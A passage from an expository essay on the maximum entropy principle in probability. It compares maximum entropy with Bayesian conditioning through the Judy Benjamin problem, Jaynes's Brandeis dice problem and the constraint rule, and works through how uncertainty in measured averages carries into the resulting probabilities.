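Jaynes's main reply was that an expected value is a property of a probability distribution, not an event. Bayes' theorem conditions on events, so in his view a statement like "the expected value is 2.3" can serve as a constraint but has no probability of its own, and the average in Friedman and Shimony's argument makes no sense. He is right if the 2.3 describes only somebody's beliefs. But Shimony's paper defines the statement as a claim about the long-run average of the throws, which we can be unsure about.

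In *Some random observations* (1985), Jaynes also described the difficulties in the literature as transient and blamed them on conventional training in statistics.

Caticha answers by distinguishing knowing that a feature is relevant from knowing only that it has some expected value. Every function of the outcome has some expected value, so if we know nothing about the die, we have no reason to single out the number of spots. We could instead relabel the faces, counting a one as 2, a two as 3 and a three as 1. Averaging over the unknown expected value of this new feature would make a one less likely than the other faces. On Caticha's account, anyone who averages over μ is assuming that the number of spots is the relevant feature of this die. Knowing this would justify a probability below 1/3 for a two, but without that knowledge the right answer is 1/3 for every face.

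This explains why two descriptions of ignorance can lead to different probabilities, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Caticha also allows people to maximise entropy when the only special thing about a feature is that they know its expected value. Someone who is waiting to hear μ and plans to use it this way can foresee that the probability of a two will fall or stay the same. To foresee this, they need to know only that they will be told μ, not that μ is relevant.

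### The Judy Benjamin problem

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, published a related puzzle in 1981 in which the evidence is a conditional probability. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) retells it. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. Her map has a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. The radio goes dead before she learns anything else. How likely is it now that she is in Blue territory?

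Van Fraassen put the question to many seminars and conference audiences, and they overwhelmingly answered that the probability of being in Blue territory is still 1/2, because the message was only about Red territory. Maximum entropy gives 0.533. We can write the message as an ordinary constraint by defining a feature that equals 1 in the Red Headquarters area, −3 in the Red Second Company area and 0 in Blue territory, and requiring its expected value to be zero. The solution gives each Blue area a probability of 0.266, the Red Headquarters area 0.351 and the Red Second Company area 0.117.

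The entropy of the whole map is the entropy of the choice between Blue and Red, plus the average entropy within each half. At the maximum, each half therefore gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its own internal entropy. For Blue, with two equally likely areas, this is 2. A 3 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.562 nats, and exp(0.562) is 1.755, so the uneven split makes Red count as 1.755 areas instead of two. The probability of Blue is

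2 / (2 + 1.755) ≈ 0.533.

Any uneven split would raise the probability of Blue, whichever Red area it favoured. If Judy knew in advance that such a message was coming, she could expect to become more confident that she was among friends, almost regardless of what she heard. Friedman and Shimony found the same pattern with the die. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being at enemy headquarters seemed to have led Judy into "wishful thinking".

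But the intuitive answer also has a problem, which van Fraassen credited to Peter Williams. Suppose the message had put all the probability within Red on the Headquarters area. That seems equivalent to telling Judy that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on this leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. Maximum entropy also gives 2/3. Van Fraassen considered this case enough to reject a rule that always gives 1/2.

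Grove and Halpern defend 1/2 by treating the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, not as an order to Judy to change her beliefs. Before the message, Judy is unsure what probabilities headquarters gives to the four areas, and she treats every set of probabilities as equally likely. The report is an event in this larger space of possibilities, so she can condition on it. Under these assumptions, how headquarters divides the probability within Red is independent of how much it gives to Blue, so the report gives her no information about Blue. If she adopts the average of what headquarters might believe, her probability of Blue stays at 1/2 for any announced odds.

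Grove and Halpern escape Williams's objection by reading an announced certainty as a probability within a tiny distance of one. This reading is a little delicate, because a probability of 0.999 and a flat statement that Judy is not in the area then lead to very different answers. They also acknowledge that a different prior over headquarters' beliefs, or a different list of messages it might have sent, could change the result. Their 1/2 is no more automatic than the 0.533, but Judy can inspect and dispute the assumptions behind it.

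*Updating Probabilities* (2014), by Grünwald and Halpern, cites a theorem of Seidenfeld's that applies when the evidence is a conditional probability, as it is here. Under very weak conditions, the theorem rules out any other account of the radio message that would make 0.533 the result of conditioning. Judy's case is therefore more than a clash with untrained intuition, because a Bayesian who modelled the source of the message in full would almost never arrive at the maximum entropy answer.

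### How finely to divide the outcomes

Judy's answer also depends on how many areas she divides Blue territory into, even though the terrain is the same. If she treats it as a single area, maximum entropy gives Blue a probability of 1/3 before the message and 0.363 after it. If she divides it into four, the probability rises from 0.667 to 0.695. With k Blue areas, it rises from k/(k + 2) to k/(k + 1.755).

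Part of this dependence disappears if Judy starts from a prior and moves to the closest distribution in KL divergence. If her prior gives each half of the map probability 1/2, the message raises the probability of Blue to 0.533 however finely she subdivides it. But she needs a reason for the 1/2. If she got it by counting areas, the result still depends on the choice of areas. She might instead know that the platoon landed near the centre of the map, which is information that an entropy calculation over named areas would have missed.

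### Supposing, updating and starting afresh

Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, argued that the controversy comes from confusing updating with supposing. Updating means changing our beliefs when we learn something, while supposing means asking what the chances would be if some condition held and the rest changed as little as possible. Skyrms thought maximum entropy was reasonable for supposing but not for updating.

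In Seidenfeld's die example, maximum entropy assigns probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466 to rolling 1, 3 and 5. These are sensible values for a die that never shows an even number but still averages 3.5, but they are a poor description of what we should believe about one roll of a normal die after hearing that it was odd.

Skyrms's case against updating rests on dynamic coherence, which requires our present beliefs to fit our plans for revising them. Suppose that while we wait to hear μ, we pay a third of a dollar for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the three-faced die shows a two. After hearing μ, we sell the ticket at our new probability. We break even if μ is 2 and lose money otherwise. At μ = 2.5 the loss is 6.6 cents. Someone who knows our rule for updating can plan this trade without knowing anything about the die.

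Adom Giffin and Caticha take the opposite view, that a single rule covers both conditioning and maximum entropy. Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, defines information as whatever constrains rational beliefs, so an observed event and an expected value are both constraints. The update that minimises KL divergence from a prior q can therefore handle both. If the only constraint is that an event A has happened, then every p that gives A a probability of one satisfies

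D(p‖q) = D(p‖q(·|A)) − log q(A).

The last term does not depend on p, so the closest distribution is q conditioned on A, which is Bayes' answer. When someone has data x about an unknown quantity θ and also a constraint on the expected value of f(θ), the result combines the two:

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) q(x|θ) exp(λ f(θ)).

Suppose a bag contains three coins, with chances of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. We draw one at random and it lands heads. Bayes' theorem gives the three coins probabilities of 0.200, 0.333 and 0.467, and the expected chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.553. If we have separate information that the expected chance must still be 0.5 after the toss, the joint rule gives 0.324, 0.353 and 0.324. If 0.5 was only the average for the coins in the bag, the probabilities from Bayes' theorem remain correct.

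The order of the steps can therefore matter. If we impose an expected value of 3.5 on a die and then learn that the roll was odd, each odd face gets probability 1/3. If we learn that the roll was odd and then impose 3.5, faces 1, 3 and 5 get 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. Giffin and Caticha see no contradiction, because the constraint applies at different times in the two cases. This resolves Seidenfeld's example well but helps much less with the other two puzzles, because Judy's 0.533 already comes from the joint rule and the probability of a two on the three-faced die can still only fall.

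Jon Williamson's version of objective Bayesianism does not involve updating. The three norms that Williamson and Landes defend govern what people should believe given all their present evidence. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) explains that this approach has no priors or posteriors and assumes no functional relationship between a person's earlier and later beliefs. By contrast, Jaynes used maximum entropy to find a prior and then conditioned on later evidence.

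The probabilities after an odd roll depend on what the evidence still requires. If the 3.5 average is a fact about the die's physical chances, it doesn't restrict how the odd rolls are divided among one, three and five, because the even faces can make up the difference. Equivocating between the three then gives 1/3 each, as Bayes does. If the evidence somehow required this particular roll to have an expected value of 3.5, Williamson's norms would give 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466, and conditioning would be wrong.

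Friedman and Shimony's argument doesn't work against someone who denies that present beliefs must be averages of future ones, but that person still loses money on the ticket trade. *Invariant Equivocation* also finds that Williamson's approach depends on the language. Adding sentences for expressing evidence about the chances can change the recommended beliefs about the original outcomes, even when we have no such evidence.

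### A die from a novelty store

The argument revived in 2014 with another three-faced die. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, imagined that it came from a novelty store, so that nobody had reason to think it fair. A friend throws it many times and reports only that the average was 2. Maximum entropy gives each face 1/3. But the probability of a one could be anything from 0 to 1/2, and so could that of a three, while the probability of a two could be as high as 1. Treating all these dice as equally likely, Neapolitan and Jiang arrive at

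(1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

They find this answer intuitively appealing and suggest that we might well prefer to bet on a two. Masterton's rival form of objective Bayesianism equivocates over possible sets of probabilities rather than outcomes. *Invariant Equivocation* shows that this amounts to choosing the centre of mass of all the sets of probabilities the evidence permits. For the novelty die, this is again (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

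Miller and Soleimani (2015) replied in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* that the maximum entropy answer has the stronger objective basis. They rely on a counting argument like Wallis's and a theorem in information theory. Under this theorem, nearly all the probability in N throws of a die with entropy H falls on about exp(NH) typical sequences, which are roughly equally likely. Among dice that average 2, the fair one has the most typical sequences.

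Twelve throws are enough to show the disagreement. If they average 2, there must be as many ones as threes, so the number of twos is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12. If these seven cases get equal weight, half of the throws are twos on average. If all 73,789 sequences that average 2 get equal weight instead, the share of twos is 35 percent, and it approaches a third as the number of throws grows. Miller and Soleimani's counting argument needs the equal weighting of sequences, which is hard to justify for a die that may well be loaded. The theorem about typical sequences doesn't justify it either, because a die with probabilities (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) has fewer typical sequences than a fair die but produces one of them just as reliably.

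Miller and Soleimani also raised technical concerns about the Bayesian analysis that Neapolitan and Jiang used as support. The analysis has a weak point, because it allows a wide range of prior beliefs about the die but also assumes that all face counts with an average roll of 2 are equally probable. That assumption follows from a prior that treats all dice as equally likely, and it conflicts with most other priors. If our prior confidence that the die is fair is equivalent to having seen each face 50 times, consistent conditioning on a long run that averages 2 gives a probability of about 0.336 for rolling a two, very close to the maximum entropy answer.

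Correcting this helps Neapolitan and Jiang's main conclusion that the right method depends on the case. They would accept maximum entropy for a die from a reputable supplier but not for one from a novelty store. Friedman and Shimony's argument supports them on the novelty die. If all dice are equally likely, the probability of a two is 1/2 when μ is 2 and falls steadily to zero as μ approaches 1 or 3. Weighted by how likely each μ is, these probabilities average 1/3, as they must to match the probability of a two before μ is known. Anyone who starts at 1/3 and is unsure of μ must be prepared to raise the probability of a two for some values of μ, which maximum entropy never does.

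## A die whose average was measured: from sample mean to expected value

In Jaynes's wording of the Brandeis problem, 4.5 is the reported average of past throws, not a known expected value. Jaynes then asks what maximum entropy gives "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint" (quoted in van Enk 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*). This interpretation, called the constraint rule, turns a fact about N past throws into a condition on the probabilities for the next one.

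The rule can fail badly when N is small. Suppose the die has been thrown once and landed on six. The average is 6, so the rule sets the expected value of the next throw to 6. Only a die that always shows a six has that expected value, so someone who follows the rule is certain of another six. Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, rejects this conclusion even after six sixes in six throws. He complains that students of maximum entropy never learn whether the number of throws behind an average matters.

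Laplace had a more cautious rule. If k of N throws have shown a particular face, the probability that the next throw shows it is (k + 1)/(N + 6), so one six raises the probability of another from 1/6 to 2/7. The rule follows from treating all sets of six probabilities as equally likely before the first throw. If the throws so far average a, it implies that the expected value of the next one is

(Na + 21) / (N + 6).

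For a measured average of 4.5, the expected value by this reckoning is 4.0 after six throws, 4.44 after a hundred and 4.494 after a thousand. Jaynes specified a very large number of throws, so the constraint rule gets the expected value almost exactly right in his case. But the rule is a good approximation only for long runs, and people often apply it to short ones.

### Jaynes's argument for the rule

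Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that in practice the available information consists of data, so people need a rule for turning data into constraints before they can maximise entropy. Uffink rejects Jaynes's justification for the usual rule and argues that other rules lead to very different probabilities.

In 1979, Jaynes argued that we are always justified in equating the expected value with the sample average, because maximum likelihood also equates them. Caticha calls this conclusion "doubly wrong".

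The calculation can set the multiplier of a family of distributions, but it gives no reason for choosing that family, so it doesn't show that the number of spots is the relevant feature. Someone who started with the square of the number of spots could use the same argument to show that its expected value must equal its sample average, and would usually get a different distribution.

The other mistake is to ignore prior beliefs about the multiplier λ. If π(λ) is the prior density, the most probable λ after N throws satisfies

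expected value = sample average + (1/N) d log π(λ)/dλ.

Suppose that before seeing any throws we think λ is probably close to zero, its value for a fair die, and give it a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. If ten throws then average 4.5, the most probable λ gives an expected value of about 4.22. If a thousand throws have the same average, it gives 4.496. This correction to the sample mean shrinks as N grows, but Jaynes's argument does not include it.

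The rule also seems more natural than it should because many familiar distributions have a single peak, so their expected value is also a likely value. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, gives a counterexample from exponential models of random networks. The distributions in these models often have two peaks, with the expected value between them, where hardly any networks fall. A researcher who matches the expected value to an observed network can therefore get a model that would almost never produce a network like the observed one.

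The value we choose for the constraint affects the probabilities we assign to a die. If six throws average 4.5 and we maximise entropy using that average, the probability of a six is 0.347. If we use Laplace's expected value instead, the constraint is 4.0 and the probability of a six is 0.247.

We could also take the report literally and require only that the N throws it describes average 4.5. Maximising entropy over all sequences of N + 1 throws then makes every sequence that fits the report equally probable. The report doesn't restrict the last throw, so each face has a probability of 1/6 on that throw, however large N is. With this rule, maximum entropy agrees exactly with Bayesian conditioning, because the constraint is an event that has happened. Uffink argues more generally that whether the two methods conflict depends crucially on the choice of rule.

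### Old throws and new throws

The literal rule gives all sequences equal weight, as does van Campenhout and Cover's conditional limit theorem, which defenders often cite in support of Jaynes's answer. The rule may still seem perverse, because a long run of high throws doesn't change its prediction for the next one. The theorem is about one of the throws that went into the average, whereas Jaynes asked about the next throw.

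A short run shows how the theorem works. Suppose a die is certainly fair and six throws average 5, for a total of 30. There are 456 such sequences, all equally probable. If the first throw is a six, the other five must total 24, which can happen in 205 ways. If it is a one, they must total 29, which can happen in only five. Counting the other faces in the same way gives these probabilities for a first throw of one to six:

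(0.011, 0.033, 0.077, 0.154, 0.276, 0.450).

The maximum entropy probabilities for an expected value of 5 are

(0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255, 0.478),

which are already fairly close.

The two sets converge as N grows because the probabilities of neighbouring faces approach a constant ratio, as in the exponential form. Let W(s) be the number of ways in which the other N − 1 throws can total s. If the overall total is Na, the probability that the first throw shows i spots is proportional to W(Na − i). Each extra spot on the first throw lowers the total the others must reach, and because they average well above 3.5, they can reach a lower total in more ways. In the run of six, going from a one to a two on the first throw triples the number of ways, while going from a five to a six multiplies it by 1.63. When N is large, a few spots are small compared with the total, so log W is almost a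 straight line over that range. Each extra spot then multiplies the probability by nearly the same factor, about 1.88.

Shalizi derives the distribution of a small physical system in the same way. The system corresponds to the first throw and its surroundings to the other throws, with their total energy fixed. In his view, maximum entropy is a shortcut here for an exact probability calculation, and the theorem does not establish it as a general law of inference.

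Treating the sample mean as the expected value can fail badly when there are few throws. If two throws average 5, they must be a four and a six in either order, or two fives. For a fair die, the first throw is therefore equally likely to be a four, five or six. Maximum entropy with an expected value of 5 instead gives a combined probability of 13 percent to one, two and three, which are impossible here.

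Each of the 456 sequences can continue in six equally probable ways, so each face has a probability of 1/6 on the seventh throw. The same is true after a million throws that average 4.5. Mohammad-Djafari observes in *Yet Another Analysis of Dice Problems* that if we assume the die is fair, past throws do not change what we should expect from future ones. We can then only regard the high average as an extraordinary coincidence.

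Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, distinguishes retrodiction, which is inference about an old throw, from prediction, which is inference about a new one. He finds that most derivations of maximum entropy, including Shore and Johnson's, cover only retrodiction. Counting is enough for retrodiction, but prediction also requires induction, meaning some reason to treat the old throws as evidence about the new one. Weighting all sequences equally provides no such reason, so Wallis-style counting over real throws cannot justify 0.347 as the probability that the next throw is a six.

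### What a Bayesian learns from the average

To learn from the average, we have to start with some doubt about the die. Take the three-faced die again, and suppose that before any throws we consider all possible dice equally likely. We then learn that its long-run average is 2.3. The remaining possibilities lie on a line from (0, 0.7, 0.3) to (0.35, 0, 0.65), and they are still equally likely. For the next throw we average over them, which gives the midpoint:

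(0.175, 0.35, 0.475).

Maximum entropy gives (0.195, 0.310, 0.495). After an infinitely long run, both methods agree that the expected value is 2.3, so the constraint rule does not cause the difference from the Bayesian probabilities. The methods differ in how they divide the probability among the faces once the expected value is fixed. If the Bayesian probabilities were the true ones, a forecaster who used maximum entropy would lose only about 0.004 nats per throw.

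For the six-faced die with an average of 4.5, a uniform prior over possible dice gave a six a probability of 0.342, close to Jaynes's 0.347. Frieden's result was much further from maximum entropy, which shows how much the Bayesian answer depends on its assumptions. Even with a uniform prior, the two methods can differ more at other averages. If a long run averages 3.5, maximum entropy gives every face 1/6, while van Enk gives a one or a six 0.141 each, a two or a five 0.166 each, and a three or a four 0.193 each. The middle faces get higher probabilities because a die that nearly always shows a three or a four can easily average 3.5, while one that nearly always shows a six cannot.

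The Bayesian also remains uncertain about the chance of a six, with a standard deviation of about 0.145. This makes no difference to a bet on one throw, but it does affect a bet on two. The probability of two sixes in a row is

0.342² + 0.145² ≈ 0.138,

because a first six makes it more likely that the die favours sixes. Squaring Jaynes's 0.347 would give only 0.121. Jaynes did not recommend doing this. He said that his solution was for a single toss and could not make any statement about frequencies. Van Enk thinks it rather futile to argue over 34.7 or 34.2 percent when the uncertainty is so much larger than the difference.

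We could also apply maximum entropy to our beliefs about the die. Van Enk starts from a uniform measure over all dice and requires only that the expected number of spots, averaged over our beliefs about the die, is 4.5. The probability of a six is then 0.380. If we instead require every die we still consider possible to have an expected value of exactly 4.5, the probability is 0.342 again. A comment on *putting in the numbers*, an essay about a three-faced die that averages 2.5, likewise says that maximising entropy over the possible weights of the die gives exactly the Bayesian answer. So even someone committed to maximum entropy has to decide whether to apply it to the faces or to the possible dice, and how to translate the report into a constraint.

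### Priors that lead to maximum entropy

Porta Mana asks the question the other way round: what would a Bayesian have to believe beforehand to arrive at Jaynes's answer for a new throw? One possibility is a prior density over dice that is proportional to

L! / [(Lp₁)! (Lp₂)! … (Lp₆)!],

where p₁ to p₆ are the probabilities of the faces. This is Wallis's W with L portions, extended to fractional counts. It behaves roughly like exp(L H(p)) for large L, so it strongly favours dice with high entropy.

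The result depends on how L compares with the number of throws, N. If N is much larger than L, and both are large, the throws rule out nearly every die whose expected value is not close to 4.5. Among the dice that remain, the prior puts most of its weight on the one with the greatest entropy, which gives Jaynes's answer. If L is much larger than N, the prior outweighs the data and the probabilities stay close to 1/6. L is therefore roughly the number of throws needed before maximum entropy becomes a reasonable approximation. N must also be much larger than the number of possible outcomes.

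For the three-faced die with a long-run average of 2.3, a density proportional to exp(L H(p)) gives the uniform-density answer at L = 0 and approaches the maximum entropy answer as L increases. The probabilities are (0.175, 0.35, 0.475) at L = 0 and about (0.194, 0.312, 0.494) at L = 50.

For ordinary dice, Porta Mana suggests an L of 50 or slightly more, because a die that is far from fair is difficult to make. With L = 50, six sixes in six throws raise the probability of another six to 0.248, which is more sensible than certainty. He considers maximum entropy too extreme for a new throw even after twelve throws. He expects subjects other than dice to call for different priors.

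A different prior can be just as natural and lead elsewhere. Suppose we believe that only N and the number of sixes so far matter for predicting the next six, and likewise for each of the other faces. This belief leads to a prior proportional to a product of equal powers of the six probabilities. If the power is large but still much smaller than N, the answer is the distribution that maximises Σ log p, a quantity known as Burg's entropy. For an average of 4.5 this gives

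(0.071, 0.085, 0.106, 0.140, 0.206, 0.392).

The same report of a long run averaging 4.5 therefore supports several different predictions:

| Assumption | Probability that the next throw is a six |
|---|---|
| The die is certainly fair | 0.167 |
| All dice are equally likely beforehand | 0.342 |
| Maximum entropy over faces, with the constraint rule | 0.347 |
| Maximum entropy over dice, with the constraint rule | 0.380 |
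| A prior that leads to Burg's entropy | 0.392 |

Another way to reach Jaynes's answer is to assume that the average is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information in past throws that is relevant to predicting future ones. By a theorem of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois, our predictions must then be a mixture of distributions from the exponential family, and after a long run with an average of 4.5 the mixture concentrates on Jaynes's distribution. But the assumption is drastic, because later learning that half of the same throws were sixes could not change our predictions. Since users of maximum entropy expect to add constraints as they learn more, Porta Mana prefers to justify the method with a prior over dice.

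Davis (2015), in *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints*, derives the exponential form from Bayes' theorem without choosing such a prior. He treats the expected value as the evidence and requires the update to depend only on the feature and its expected value, to give consistent answers whether we work with the outcome or the feature, and to keep independent systems independent. The derivation is a useful reply to people who see entropy and Bayes' theorem as rivals, but it starts from a known expected value, so it doesn't help someone who has only measured an average.

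Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy is "not a principle at all" but an approximation that follows from particular assumptions. This seems right for predictions based on a measured average. The conclusion would be less damaging to maximum entropy if there were an independent reason to favour high-entropy dice. One could try to derive a prior that favours them by maximising entropy at a higher level, but Porta Mana objects that this leads to an infinite regress and still leaves L undetermined.

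### Why use the average number of spots?

Anyone who has a record of the throws can calculate many other statistics besides the average. A comment on *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a discussion of Uffink's papers, imagines recording only that 40 of 100 throws showed at most two spots. The feature is 1 for a one or a two and 0 for any other face, and the constraint rule sets its expected value at 0.4. Nothing distinguishes the faces within each group, so maximum entropy gives

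(0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15).

These throws could not have averaged 4.5, because even if the other 60 were all sixes the average would be only 4.4. But they could have averaged 3.5. Suppose the faces from one to six came up 15, 25, 10, 15, 15 and 20 times. Someone who records the average of these throws will give every face 1/6. Someone who records the number of ones and twos will give the probabilities above. Using both statistics gives about

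(0.176, 0.224, 0.101, 0.128, 0.163, 0.207),

which is closer to the frequencies in the sample, though with enough statistics closer agreement becomes overfitting.

In the same discussion, a defender of maximum entropy replies that the average is a premise, and that the method gives the correct distribution for someone who knows the average. The original commenter answers that people who build models from data never know any statistic of the true distribution for certain. The defender also doesn't explain why the premise should be about the average rather than the number of ones and twos.

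Caticha's answer is to distinguish four situations that all lead people to write down the same equation, "the expected value of f is F":

- In type A, we know that the feature f is relevant to our question and we know its expected value F. The predictions are reliable if we have all the relevant constraints.
- In type B, we know that f is relevant but do not know F. We can maximise entropy with F left open and then estimate the multiplier from data.
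- In type C, we know F but have no other reason to single out f. Maximum entropy gives the best predictions available, which may still be poor.
- In type D, we know neither that f is relevant nor what F is. The equation contains no information and we should ignore it.

A measured average does not fit type A or type C, because it is not a known expected value. Someone who has only a list of throws also knows their squares, their cubes and every other function of them, and has no reason to constrain one rather than another. Caticha concludes that maximum entropy then gives no answer, unless the question makes a particular feature relevant. If we want to predict the number of spots, its expected value is surely relevant, so the constraint is of type B and we can estimate the multiplier from the throws. We have to decide case by case whether we also need the expected square or other features.

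Shalizi takes the objection further, arguing that an analyst who has all the data and assumes that the observations are independent can reduce the data to the frequency of each outcome without losing anything relevant. Maximising entropy with all those frequencies as constraints returns the same frequencies. Reducing the data further, to a few averages, assumes that those averages are sufficient and so rules out every model in which they are not. Shalizi accepts that this may be a good assumption but denies that the logic of inference requires it. He also complains that the method yields only exponential families, although many distributions found in practice have other forms.

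This objection applies more to the analyst with the full record than to the person in the Brandeis problem, who has heard only the average. That person is more like a physicist studying a gas, who can't list the states of all its molecules and can measure only a few overall quantities, such as its energy and volume.

Physics also gives a reason to choose energy. Collisions between molecules conserve their total energy, so a measurement of it remains useful. Van Enk contrasts this with the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta, which a single collision would change, making any measurement of it obsolete. When a small system exchanges energy with large surroundings, equilibrium makes its expected energy the relevant quantity even if nobody knows the value. Caticha therefore treats energy as a type B constraint and uses a thermometer reading to find the unknown multiplier. Quantum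 mechanics also determines how to count the possible states, so physicists do not face van Enk's choice between faces and dice.

For a gas, even treating a measured value as the expected value introduces almost no error. Random fluctuations in the gas's overall properties have a relative size of about one over the square root of the number of molecules, or about three parts in a trillion for 10²³ molecules. For a die, no conservation law singles out the number of spots, and a sample average can differ from the expected value by enough to change the answer.

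## An average known only approximately: carrying its uncertainty into the answer

An average of fifty throws tells us more about a die than an average of six, but the constraint rule treats the two alike. Jaynes considered this problem in 1978. Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (a title that Ferro and colleagues later used for a different proposal), report three responses from him:

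- ignore the uncertainty and treat the measured value as exact
- generalise the method so that it accepts uncertain values, which Jaynes dismissed as ad hoc
- add the uncertainty as a further constraint, for example on the variance

Cheeseman and Stutz's paper is inconsistent about which one Jaynes favoured. It is the first in the abstract and the third in the discussion. They reject both and argue that the laws of probability require the one he dismissed.

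They object to treating the value as exact because a sample fixes an average only as precisely as its size allows, and an exact constraint cannot express that precision. They object to using the variance because a variance constraint applies to the probabilities of the faces, and our uncertainty about the expected value μ is not a property of those probabilities. Suppose fifty throws of the three-faced die average 2.3. The standard error of that average is about 0.11, so its variance is about 0.012. If we entered 0.012 as the variance of the number of spots, no die would satisfy the constraint, because the lowest possible variance for a die with an expected value of 2.3 is 0.21, which occurs when the die never shows a one.

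### Passing the uncertainty through the formula

Cheeseman and Stutz start from the fact that the maximum entropy probabilities are a function of μ. If we describe our knowledge of μ by a probability distribution, the function turns it into a distribution for each face's probability. For the three-faced die,

p₂ = [√(12μ − 3μ² − 8) − 1] / 3 and p₃ = (μ − 1 − p₂) / 2,

and p₁ is whatever remains. Larger problems have no such formula, so they suggest treating the function as a straight line near the measured value. The standard error of each probability is then the standard error of μ times the slope.

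At μ = 2.3 the slopes for one, two and three spots are −0.42, −0.16 and 0.58. With a standard error of 0.11 for μ, the probabilities become

0.195 ± 0.046, 0.310 ± 0.017 and 0.495 ± 0.063.

The straight-line approximation is slightly wrong for a two. Two standard errors above 0.310 is 0.344, but maximum entropy never gives a two a probability above 1/3. The exact probability stays below this limit, falling from 0.332 to 0.262 as μ goes from two standard errors below 2.3 to two above.

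To bet on the next throw, we can average the probabilities over μ. This gives about (0.196, 0.307, 0.496), almost the same as if 2.3 were exact. So the method gives the answer a margin of error, but it does not guard against overfitting by pulling the answer towards a fair die, as a prior that favoured fair dice would.

### Margins that are too narrow

The margin on the probability of a two looks suspiciously small. Suppose the fifty throws were 10 ones, 15 twos and 25 threes, which average 2.3. Counting the twos gives an estimated probability of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.065. Cheeseman and Stutz's method uses only the average, yet it gives a standard error about a quarter as large.

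We can also compare it with a Bayesian who begins by treating all dice as equally likely and is told only the average. The throws could include anywhere from 0 to 17 ones, with 15 more threes than ones, and these eighteen possibilities are equally probable. The Bayesian therefore remains very unsure how often the die shows a two.

| Method | Probability of a two | Probability of a three |
|---|---|---|
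| Cheeseman and Stutz, from the average | 0.310 ± 0.017 | 0.495 ± 0.063 |
| Counting each face | 0.300 ± 0.065 | 0.500 ± 0.071 |
| Bayesian with all dice equally likely, from the average | 0.358 ± 0.205 | 0.462 ± 0.118 |

The extra precision in the first row comes from an assumption. The method lets μ vary but allows only one die for each μ, the one with maximum entropy. The problem is clearest when we know that μ is exactly 2. The method then gives each face a probability of exactly 1/3, with no margin of error, although a die with probabilities (1/2, 0, 1/2) fits just as well, and so does one that always shows a two.

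Cheeseman and Stutz acknowledge that their method, like the ordinary one, assumes a complete set of constraints, meaning that no other significant constraint applies. They say that without good reason to believe this, there is no good reason to believe the predictions. In terms of Della Pietra and colleagues' identity, the margins cover estimation error but not approximation error. I think they are useful to someone who has independent grounds for the choice of feature, such as a physicist measuring energy, but misleading for most dice.

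### Constraining the distribution of an average

Adding the uncertainty as a constraint makes more sense if we assign probabilities to a whole sequence of throws, because the average is then an ordinary function of the outcome. Brewer (2026) works out what such a constraint amounts to in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, noting that people would rarely know an expected value exactly. The common remedy is a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the multiplier and averages the corresponding maximum entropy distributions over it. This mixture of exponential distributions is generally not exponential itself, so it seems to have lost its connection with maximum entropy.

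Brewer shows that it has not. Suppose that T is a function of the sequence that can equal only 1, 2 or 3. Fixing the probability of each value means fixing the expected values of three features, one for each value, equal to 1 when T has that value and 0 otherwise. With a uniform reference measure, maximum entropy then gives every sequence a probability g(T), where g is whatever function produces the required probabilities for T. A mixture of exponential distributions with T as their feature also has this form, because each component depends on the sequence only through T. Averaging over an unknown expected value is therefore equivalent to constraining the entire probability distribution of T.

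One of Brewer's examples has a hundred unknown quantities, each with a uniform distribution between 0 and 100. Their average then has a standard deviation of only 2.89, so someone who claimed to know nothing about any of the quantities would be nearly certain that their average lies between 44 and 56. The average is much less certain if the quantities instead have exponential distributions with a common unknown mean, and the logarithm of that mean is uniformly distributed between −5 and 5.

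The result also shows what a hierarchical model assumes. For two throws of the three-faced die, the sequences 1–3, 2–2 and 3–1 have equal probability, however we weight the possible values of μ. Fifty twos in a row lead to the same forecast as 25 ones and 25 threes. So the model allows for uncertainty about μ but not about whether the number of spots is the right feature. With only one throw, T is the number of spots, and the constraint alone fixes all three probabilities. In Friedman and Shimony's puzzle, treating every μ as equally likely gave a two a probability of 0.236. On Brewer's account, this figure is an assumption about the die, much as Caticha argued.

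Expressing doubt about the feature requires a probability distribution over dice. *Distributional statistics of nonequilibrium* (2026) applies maximum entropy at this level, using the same two kinds of constraint that gave van Enk's two answers for the Brandeis die. Either every distribution must have the stated value, or the distributions must have it only on average. The paper also allows for uncertainty in the value, and calls perfect knowledge of it a widely adopted idealization. Even if we know that μ is exactly 2, treating all dice with that expected value as equally likely, as Neapolitan and Jiang did, leaves us uncertain about the probability of rolling a two.

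### Tolerances inside a prior

Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, also assign probabilities to whole distributions, but they make satisfying a constraint a matter of degree. In their scheme, observations enter through the likelihood, and theoretical or experimental knowledge about expected values enters through the prior. The prior density of a candidate distribution q is proportional to

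exp(H(q) − Σ q(x) g(x)²/σ²).

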